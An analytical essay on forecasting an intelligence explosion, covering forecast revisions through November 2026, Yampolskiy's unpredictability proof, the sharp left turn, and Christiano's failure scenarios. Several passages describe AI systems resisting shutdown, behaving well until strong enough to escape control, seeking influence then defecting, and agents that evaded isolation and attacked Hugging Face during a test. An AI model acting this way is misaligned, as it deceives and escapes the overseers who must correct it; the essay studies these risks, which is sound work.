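An intelligence explosion isn't certain, because it depends on both the returns to research and human decisions. If companies fully automate AI research, Forethought's simulation gave a 57% chance that at least three years of progress would happen in one year. If the chance of full automation is 90%, the chance of such an explosion is about 51%. The 90% is only an illustration, but even if automation were certain, the chance would only be 57%. Growth in the supply of chips could raise the 57% figure, and severe bottlenecks could lower it.

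AI research is likely to be automated by default. Companies are already automating it, doing so is profitable at every stage, and none of them has to intend an intelligence explosion. The evidence that an explosion would follow is weaker. I think an explosion is roughly as likely as not, which is more than enough to take seriously but far from inevitable.

The evidence best supports the claim that an explosion would be hard to stop, though how hard depends on who is trying. A company could stop its own research, but its rivals would probably carry on. A government could restrain the companies in its own country, but this might help companies abroad. A joint effort would have a better chance, and it might not need every country at first. Mowshowitz's post includes the suggestion that the United States and China would be enough to start.

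## What can be predicted about an intelligence explosion

If an intelligence explosion is about as likely as not, people preparing for one still need to know when it would start, how fast it would run, what the resulting systems would do and where it would end. Some of these may be predictable even if others aren't. After heavy snow, avalanche forecasters can identify dangerous slopes and estimate how far an avalanche would travel, but they can't predict the hour it will start. Claims that nobody can see past an intelligence explosion are mostly about what the systems would do, whereas most people who forecast one try to predict its date.

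### Predicting the result without the moves

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that prediction fails once something more intelligent than humans drives progress. At that point, which he called the Singularity, "our models must be discarded". Developments expected in a million years might arrive within a century, and the world would differ from the human past as much as humans differ from other animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future, but by 1993 even their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable.

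Yet Vinge himself predicted that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the prisoners would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set them free, even though Vinge couldn't say what it would be.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains how such a prediction can be justified. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to predict either player's moves, and in any given position he would guess the same move for both. But he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city can't predict which turns a friend will take while driving to the airport, but can be confident that they will get there.

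Such predictions can be very reliable. If one player's rating is 480 points higher than the other's, a spectator who can't predict a single move can still pick the winner 94% of the time (ignoring draws).

One reader of the essay compared this to a thermostat. Nobody can say exactly when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. But we can predict that the temperature will stay at 20°C, because the thermostat adjusts to whatever happens.

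Yudkowsky's prediction depends on knowing that Kasparov wants to win and is good enough to do so. If someone had bribed Kasparov to lose, he would lose just as reliably, and spectators who expected him to win would be wrong.

### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) tries to prove that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its final goals.

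1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof in *Unpredictability of AI* shows at most that nobody can predict every decision a smarter agent makes. The subtitle of the published version says as much, referring to "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". Someone who predicted each decision with 99% accuracy would know a great deal about what the system was going to do, but would have only a 0.004% chance of getting a thousand in a row right. The proof doesn't rule out that level of accuracy. Yampolskiy accepts that people can do better than chance, and that they can often predict the overall result without predicting the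 steps.

The proof also assumes that the person has no help. Even a weak chess player can predict a chess program's moves by running a second copy of it, as long as the program doesn't choose at random. AI companies can likewise test copies of their own systems in advance, although a system may behave differently in a test than in the real world.

The argument works only for sufficiently complicated tasks, which *What is Vinge's principle?* calls "rich" domains. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence can't play it any better. The child may not know which of several equally good moves the machine will choose, but can list them all.

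People may also fail to predict a system less intelligent than they are, so surprising behaviour is not a sign of superior intelligence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of an AI that searches for solutions where humans have difficulty looking.

Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never completely safe. His proof doesn't establish that complete safety is impossible. A chess website doesn't need to predict players' moves to guarantee that they are legal, because it rejects illegal ones. A similar guarantee would be much harder to give for an AI system acting in the world, since nobody has a complete list of harmful actions. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no single method can decide for every program whether it will behave in a certain way. But the theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

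### Where an explosion would end

The laws of physics limit, to some extent, where an explosion could end. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who argued that people can make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI by ruling out what physics forbids. Yampolskiy also quotes Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Bostrom thought the values of whoever created it would largely determine what the world looked like afterwards.

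These limits are too loose to show where AI would stop improving. Forethought guessed that software could improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching its ceiling. The top of that range is ten billion times higher than the bottom.

Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would end in perfect intelligence, or that perfect intelligence would mean knowing everything. Even an ideal reasoner would have to run experiments, might be unable to predict chaotic systems, and could lose an unbalanced game. For example, a perfect chess player who started without a queen would probably lose to a strong grandmaster.

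The final level could also differ between kinds of work. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord points out that AI might level off at tasks without such checks, even with unlimited compute. So someone could correctly predict an enormous gain in the efficiency of AI software and still be wrong about what the resulting systems could do.

### Small errors and large differences in speed

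Predictions of speed are very sensitive to the growth exponent p, which determines whether progress accelerates (above 1) or slows down (below 1). The table shows how long software takes to become a million times more efficient (twenty doublings) if the first doubling takes six months.

| Growth exponent p | First three doublings take | Twenty doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19.3 months | 20.9 years |
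| 0.95 | 18.6 months | 14.2 years |
| 1 | 18 months | 10 years |
| 1.05 | 17.4 months | 7.3 years |
| 1.1 | 16.8 months | 5.6 years |

After three doublings, the fastest and slowest cases are only two and a half months apart, and progress in the fastest is about 1.5 times as fast as in the slowest. That difference would be hard to measure, since METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up at Anthropic of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. By the twentieth doubling, the two cases are 15 years apart.

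Estimates of the returns to research, r, are too imprecise to help. If doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (λ = 0.6), the whole table corresponds to values of r between 0.86 and 1.2. Forethought's range was much wider, from 0.4 to 3.6.

The same error matters less if p is well above 1. At p = 1.4, twenty doublings take 2.1 years, and at p = 1.5 they take 1.7 years. An explosion far above the threshold would therefore be easier to time than one near it, but would leave much less time to use the forecast.

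More precise measurements would not remove all the uncertainty. Ord shows that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about how growth continues outside that range. Suppose software has doubled ten times, and each doubling took 7% less time than the one before. If this pattern continues, the extrapolated curve reaches infinity at a finite date. But if training runs can't get any shorter than they are now, the acceleration may be about to stop. The ten measurements would be the same in both cases. Progress that has been slowing down could also speed up again if someone found a much faster way to train models.

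Ord still regards measured returns above 1 as evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 as evidence against. He also suggests looking at whether the returns are rising or falling, and how much shorter each round of improvement could become. His result is about growth to infinity. An explosion in the weaker sense is easier to detect, because anyone with good data could see that three years of progress had just happened in six months, but they couldn't tell from the data how long the explosion would last.

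### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but added that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

The extrapolation starts from Cotra's estimate that AI already makes researchers about ten times as fast. That estimate assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally. The extrapolation also assumes that better models will keep increasing the speed-up.

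That last assumption greatly affects the result. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace would happen over the next year if the pace is now twice the old one and rises in steps.

| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next year |
|---|---|
| It stays the same | 2 years |
| It doubles every six months | 3 years |
| It doubles every three months | 7.5 years |
| It doubles every two months | 21 years |

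METR's data don't show which of these is closest to the truth. The acceleration can compound only if AI improves researchers' productivity faster than ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that, on average, it hadn't yet done so.

Even if AI research did speed up this much, superintelligence might not follow immediately. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer often think the later obstacles lie elsewhere, for example in collecting data on other kinds of work, and METR's findings give them no reason to change that view. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

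In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes when AI will fully automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that automation is coming sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion would follow.

### From "AI 2027" to November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published unusually detailed forecasts and revised them often. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggests thinking of the scenario as faster than about 80%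 of the possibilities.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives a median estimate of about a year between AI that could do all of a company's coding and superintelligence, with wide margins of error.

The table shows how Kokotajlo's forecasts have changed. The milestones differ, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
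| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | median 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | median 2028 |
| Early 2026 | AI that replaces human programmers | median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that replaces human programmers | median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | AI that replaces the best human AI researchers | likely in 2027 |

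AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April revision. By August the group was dissatisfied with its main method, which extrapolated METR's time horizon to the point where AI could replace programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knew how long the horizon would have to be, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers, and their dates moved only slightly earlier.

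The largest revision came in November, after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and four colleagues all now expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The forecast's several methods gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Extending the recent rate of progress without any further acceleration gave a date in the second half of 2027, so the forecast depends less on compounding than Cotra's does. But the methods rely heavily on the same few sources, mainly METR's assessment and Anthropic's figures. If those overstate the effect of AI, most of the dates are too early.

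The February date comes from the group's existing model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The group estimates from METR's findings that this happened, so it kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate and took the date from those. If the model gave this outcome a low probability because of an error in the model, the remaining simulations may be wrong too. The group looked for such an error but reached no firm conclusion.

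Other forecasters have also moved their dates forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, long the best-known defender of smooth progress, now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. But many people remain sceptical. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in late November, Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil is one of the three who argued that the future of AI is already written, so someone can think that full automation is inevitable and still expect it to take many years.

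Part of this spread comes from asking different questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two questions from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. But Sarma and colleagues also find that experts disagree a great deal even when they share definitions and data.

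### How past forecasts have erred

The earliest forecasts were too early. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge, who quoted this prediction, said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He gave exact years because AI enthusiasts had spent the previous thirty years predicting that it would arrive within thirty years.

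Recent forecasts have more often predicted dates that were too late. Cotra's influential 2020 forecast compared the computing power AI would need with what biological brains use, and put human-level AI around the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that most of the assumptions critics attacked have held up, but that the date no longer seems plausible. Survey estimates have also moved earlier. The median estimate of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the median in a similar survey the year before.

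Short-range forecasts have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon METR measured would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already looked much too low. We may never know by how much, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

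"AI 2027" erred in the other direction on most of its numbers. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, which they later revised to about 75%. Three of the predictions show how mixed the results were:

| | "AI 2027" | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
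| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The coding score had started at 72%, so it rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. If AI had continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's final year would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Instead, AI's effect on research began to grow faster. By November 2026 the group estimated that it was five months ahead of the scenario, even though ordinary measures of progress had been behind the scenario.

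Forecasters whose earlier dates were too late may overcorrect and predict dates that are too early. Kokotajlo moved his dates later for more than a year before moving them earlier again, which suggests that a forecaster's past errors are a poor guide to future ones. Sarma and colleagues add that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show which methods are reliable.

### How far ahead each part can be known

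Some things are predictable years in advance. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in compute and investment help predict the future, as do scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance varies with the size of its training run. These trends made it reasonable to expect that AI would keep improving and that companies would use it for more of their research. It is also safe to predict that a very capable system will usually succeed at what it tries to do and will not break the laws of physics.

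The start and early pace of an explosion are probably predictable only months ahead, and mainly by people inside AI companies. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought a large speed-up by November was very unlikely, but Anthropic had already privately estimated that AI had almost doubled the speed of its research. The forecasters' main problem may have been that they couldn't see this estimate. Sarma and colleagues say that how much AI speeds up AI research is the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and that the companies are best placed to track it.

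But the companies don't know how long an acceleration would last or at what level it would end. Both depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find and on limits that nobody has reached yet. A company could know that its research was going three times as fast as a year earlier and still not know whether it would soon be going thirty times as fast or slowing down.

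## Whether unpredictability is the main danger

Would an intelligence explosion still be dangerous if everyone had an accurate forecast of it years in advance? Would it still be dangerous if ability grew smoothly, without a jump? The answers help show how much of the danger comes from its unpredictability.

| Danger | With a full forecast | With smooth progress |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise: nobody has time to prepare | Mostly disappears | Shrinks, unless progress is very fast |
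| Misalignment: AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend | Remains | Remains, but developers have more chances to find and fix it |
| Speed: society can't adapt quickly enough | Remains, though people can prepare | Remains |
| Concentration of power: whoever leads can dominate everyone else | Remains, and might get worse | Remains |

A full forecast here means knowing when the explosion will start, how fast AI ability will rise and where it will level off, but not what a particular system will do. If developers could also predict a system's behaviour, they would know whether it was safe before they built it, and misalignment would be much less of a danger. So unpredictable behaviour is a large part of the problem, whereas not knowing the course of the explosion mainly makes other dangers worse.

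### What surprise adds

Surprise does harm only if people needed to prepare. A commenter on *Continuity assumptions*, a forum post about expectations of smooth or sudden AI progress, notes that the speed of progress wouldn't matter if alignment methods always turned out to be good enough.

People would need to do a lot before an intelligence explosion begins. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that new treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence might not speed this up much. Suppose a treaty takes four years and the explosion lasts one. Governments that start negotiating when the explosion begins would finish three years after it ends, but with five years' notice they could finish in time. Smooth progress would give them enough notice only if the early, slower part lasted long enough and they recognised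 it.

Even a perfect forecast of AI ability would leave some surprises. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the discoveries and inventions of the century after 1925 arriving within ten years. Someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict them would still have missed many of the most important ones.

Surprise was once more central to the case that AI is dangerous. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three parts of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* that depend on a jump:

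- One AI system gets so far ahead of all others that it can take control of the world.
- Developers can't learn to align AI by trial and error.
- A system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once they can't stop it. Without a jump, weaker systems would probably try this first and fail, and people would notice.

Christiano and Grace kept misalignment as the main concern but dropped the assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly. According to a summary posted below Adamczewski's essay, one AI system must be far ahead of the other AI systems to take over, but AI systems only have to be far ahead of people for people to lose control of the future.

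Other writers worried about dangers that don't involve misalignment, such as misuse and war between great powers. Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the older ones.

The change may be smaller than it looks. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* points out that people often confuse fast progress with discontinuous progress, and one of Adamczewski's readers had the impression that many people who worried about a jump had never thought it likely. If a jump has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to catastrophe half the time, it adds five percentage points to the risk. That is a good reason to prepare for a jump even while expecting smooth progress.

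### An unpredictable path to a predictable outcome

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, though they don't claim to know how it would do so. Their introduction, which Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, separates "hard calls" from "easy calls". Predicting the winning lottery numbers is a hard call, but predicting that someone who buys a ticket will almost certainly lose is an easy one. Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar point, that one could predict Kasparov would win a chess game without being able to predict his moves.

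The book also contains a fictional story of an AI takeover. *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, explains that any particular story is unlikely to come true, but that many paths lead to the same outcome.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, unpredictability isn't the main danger, because people already know the most important fact about the outcome, and a better forecast would only tell them when to expect it.

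But the lottery example doesn't show that the outcome of building superintelligence is also easy to predict. Suppose a superintelligence that tried to take over would have ten independent ways to do it, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one would work is 97%. But all ten depend on the superintelligence trying to take over. If the chance of that is 50%, the overall chance of a takeover is 49%, and adding more ways could not raise it above 50%.

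The most important question is therefore whether training would give a superintelligence aims that conflict with human survival. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* criticizes the book for basing its case for this on an analogy with evolution and mostly ignoring how evolution differs from reinforcement learning. (A commenter replies that the detailed arguments may be in the online supplement.) Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also considers the matter open. We know the odds in a lottery because we know how the draw works, but nobody understands nearly as well how training determines an AI system's aims.

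### The sharp left turn

A jump in ability could make misalignment much harder to deal with. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities start to carry over to situations far outside its training, but its good behaviour doesn't.

Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in plain English, let their operators remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes good enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. It reasons well in these new fields, but it no longer lets people shut it down, because it can now work out that staying switched on would help with almost any aim it might have.

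Soares argues that AI systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from many different tasks, so training pushes them towards similar general skills. But those skills can serve almost any aim, and no equally strong force pushes systems towards the aim their developers intended. A system with false beliefs about engineering will find that its bridges fall down, but it may never encounter a fact that corrects a wrong aim.

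Human evolution is Soares's main example. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, partly by making them enjoy food and sex. When humans became able to understand this, they kept pursuing those pleasures and invented contraception rather than adopting leaving descendants as their goal.

A sharp left turn doesn't require recursive self-improvement, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains. But an intelligence explosion could cause one very quickly. If the same abilities developed over many years, developers might see good behaviour break down in one area at a time, while they could still switch the system off.

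Critics doubt that evolution is a good guide. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that the human leap had causes specific to evolution. People learn much faster than their genes change, but most of what they learned died with them until they could pass it on through culture. AI training doesn't discard most of what a system learns.

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can choose which behaviour to reward. He expects that humans bred for friendliness would be friendly across the current range of ability, but might not be at levels far above it.

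Some critics go further and argue that alignment generalises better than capability, because an AI that really wants to help people can apply that aim in any field, including one it knows little about. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people would supervise the AI.

The two sides also disagree about whether training creates a real aim to help or only helpful behaviour in familiar situations. Tests may not show the difference. Similarly, testing a program on 0 and 1 would not show whether it returns the number or its square, but testing it on 10 would, because the result would be either 10 or 100.

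Soares accepts that this makes the theory awkward to test. He doesn't count correct answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he expects most of today's sceptics to remain sceptical until it is too late. AI has become much more general since 2022 without an obvious jump. This weakens the prediction that the turn will be sharp, but it is weaker evidence about how well good behaviour will persist in systems far more capable than today's.

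### Small failures as warnings

If progress is smooth, weak systems may fail in ways that warn people before stronger ones arrive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely on this idea in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In their example, a robot that has to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave such a system an important job.

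This works well for systems that misunderstand instructions, but a system that understands its situation may behave well until it is strong enough to escape human control. Suppose its chance of escaping is its ability divided by the sum of its ability and the strength of the defences, and it tries only when it has even odds. Raising the defences from 10 to 40 then makes it wait until its ability reaches 40 instead of 10. Stronger defences delay the first attempt, but that attempt still succeeds half the time and comes from a more capable system.

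Systems can also misjudge their chances. One that thinks it has a 50% chance of success but really has a 10% chance will usually fail and reveal the problem. Among many systems, the first to try will tend to be those that overestimate their chances the most. Smooth progress therefore makes a useful warning more likely, because people will use many systems that are slightly too weak to succeed, whereas after a jump there may be no such systems.

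But Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, worries that people won't take expensive precautions without a clear warning, and that if they catch every small failure early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would warn them.

The world got a fairly large warning in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and California later sued the company.

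The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* shows how such an incident can change someone's mind. It concludes that AI models seem aligned only because companies have surrounded them with fragile safeguards. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Someone less worried could see the incident as a badly contained test rather than an early attempt to escape human control.

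Even a clear warning may not lead to a solution. One reader of Adamczewski's essay points out that early misalignment may be obvious but hard to fix, and that people may keep using a misaligned system because it is still useful. Another imagines decades of worsening accidents, each followed by bitter political arguments. In that scenario, some countries ban the research, while others speed it up in the hope that smarter AI will help with alignment.

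### How smooth progress could end badly

Christiano expects smooth progress, but *What failure looks like* describes two ways it could still end in disaster. In one, people gradually lose control because AI is much better at achieving what they can measure than what they want.

A police force that wants less crime may judge its AI system by how few complaints the force receives. If the system can spend a week either preventing one crime, and so one complaint, or discouraging ten victims from complaining, the second option is ten times as good by that measure. At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As society becomes more complicated, they need AI to choose the measures too, and they have to judge that AI by something they can measure.

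Companies and governments would have the same problem. People might get richer for years, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

A forecast might not help much. In Christiano's story, many people sense that something is wrong, but countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Reversing course may also become impossible. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined a society that had handed over its work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, AI systems would be doing almost all the work in the world. They wouldn't want to give it back, and together they could stop people from taking it.

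The second kind of failure ends suddenly, even if AI ability rises smoothly. Some AI systems may learn to seek influence. They would do well in training because good results bring them more influence, and they would keep behaving well for as long as that remained true. Society would come to depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack could then cause some systems to fail, and the influence-seeking ones would no longer have a reason to cooperate. Christiano thinks faster progress would make both kinds of failure worse, but he is worried even if people have several years to respond.

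A more abstract version of the problem appears in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They define a gap between AI capability and people's ability to control it:

gap = capability − control

Control includes evaluating AI systems, monitoring them and stopping them when necessary. Whenever capability grows faster than control, it gains on control, with or without a sudden jump. Suppose capability starts at 10 and grows by 3 a year, while control starts at 14 and grows by 2 a year. Capability catches up after four years and is ahead from then on, although both grow at a constant rate.

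This follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence that capability is growing faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that nobody has a common scale for the two. The gap may already be dangerous even if it stays constant, or may be harmless as it widens if the safeguards are still more than good enough. A single score could also hide a serious weakness, since good monitoring may not make up for giving a system access it should never have had.

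The danger also depends on how often AI systems change compared with how long people need to respond. If an important change arrives every two months and a safety assessment takes six, two more changes will arrive before the first assessment is finished. A perfect forecast of the release dates wouldn't solve this, but delaying each release until its assessment was finished would.

### Too fast even if everyone sees it coming

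MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 running ten times as fast to show how rapid change would affect decision-making. The Second World War would have lasted about seven months. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the US government had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a different and much riskier course.

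If everything sped up equally, history would just happen faster. But people can't think ten times as fast, and many institutions have fixed schedules. It would be more like living through a century of technological change at the normal pace, with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

A forecast helps only with what people can do in advance. Suppose regulators need two years to write rules for a new technology after they first see it. If a new generation of the technology appears every five years, the rules are up to date for three years out of every five. If the technology develops ten times as fast, a new generation appears every six months, and the rules are four generations behind when they come into force, even if regulators knew the schedule in advance.

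AI advisers could speed up the work, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect them to help considerably. But people would still have to understand the advice, and institutions would still follow their own procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. Governments could let AI make the decisions instead, but that would be safe only if the AI was aligned.

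The share of society that would face this problem depends on what AI speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a smaller speed-up in fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. An explosion limited to AI research would at first give most regulators less to do than MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed century suggests.

### Power for whoever leads

AI can also be dangerous when it does what its owners want. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to obey. An automated army and bureaucracy could remove this check on power. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people might seize power this way before AI systems could do so on their own, because a takeover is easier with help from people who already have some power.

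Smooth growth can turn a small lead into a very large one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a simple model in which two economies follow the same growth curve, but one is a fixed time ahead. If the size of each economy is e^t, where t is time, growth is exponential and the ratio between them stays the same. If it is e^(t²), growth keeps accelerating. With a lead of one unit of time, the leader's economy is larger than the follower's by these factors:

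| Time | Exponential growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 148 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 1,097 |

Neither curve has a jump, and the follower is always one unit of time behind. The model leaves out leaks and copying, which Hanson expected to keep rivals close.

A reliable forecast could make this danger worse. A country that knew its rival would soon be 148 times as rich would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage it while it still could, but might wait if it was unsure.

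But a forecast could also encourage cooperation. If leaders knew how large the gains would be, they might care more about getting them safely than about getting the largest share. Half of an economy that has grown a hundredfold is 50 times as large as the whole economy was before. This reasoning could prevent a conflict only if each side trusted the other to share.

### If AI is a normal technology

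Narayanan and Kapoor think the intelligence explosion is the wrong way to picture AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into useful products and people have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station.

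They also reject the idea of AI climbing past humans on a scale of intelligence. They focus instead on power, the ability to change the world, which people gain by using tools, including AI. They predict, for example, that AI won't be much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. Similarly, in early 2025, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until more measurements resolved the question. They argue that while we don't know which picture of AI is right, governments should try to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient to unexpected events.

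They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few organisations because this would concentrate power. But they accept that making powerful AI widely available could release an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible. The case for their policy therefore depends partly on whether an intelligence explosion could happen.

In *AI is not normal technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that jobs may change slowly. But slow effects don't show that AI is like earlier technologies, or that people can control it without technical breakthroughs.

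The argument that change will be slow is also weakest inside AI companies, which can use a new system in their own research without waiting for hospitals or factories to adopt it. AI can also cause harm during development. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, although Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it.

Good performance in unimportant jobs also doesn't prove that a system is safe to trust with important ones, since it might behave well only until it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can look for it by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI systems. They may be right, but then their optimism depends on developers solving that problem before relying on the systems.

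In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the "normal technology" view is correct unless or until there is a discontinuity, and that he wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement. But a smooth acceleration of AI research could also undermine this view if it were fast enough, because AI companies could then have systems far beyond today's before the rest of society had adapted to the current ones.

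## How an intelligence explosion could be steered without a reliable forecast

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI race to driving near the Grand Canyon in fog so thick that you can hardly see your own hand. Häggström wants the driver to stop, because slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour wouldn't be enough.

In thinner fog, slowing down could be enough. A car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour needs over 60 metres to stop, including the driver's reaction time, but at 50 it needs only about 25. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead would go over the edge at 90 but stop in time at 50, even without knowing in advance where the edge was.

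People could steer an intelligence explosion in a similar way, without a reliable forecast. They would have to observe what AI can do, decide how to respond, and act before its abilities had grown far beyond what they observed.

### How a review becomes too slow

Suppose a safety review takes 90 days while AI research continues. The table shows how much progress happens during the review, and how short the review would have to be to limit that progress to what 90 days produced at the old pace.

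| Pace of research | Progress during a 90-day review, at the old pace | Review time that lets through 90 days of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 90 days | 90 days |
| Twice as fast | 180 days | 45 days |
| 5 times as fast | 15 months | 18 days |
| 10 times as fast | about 2½ years | 9 days |

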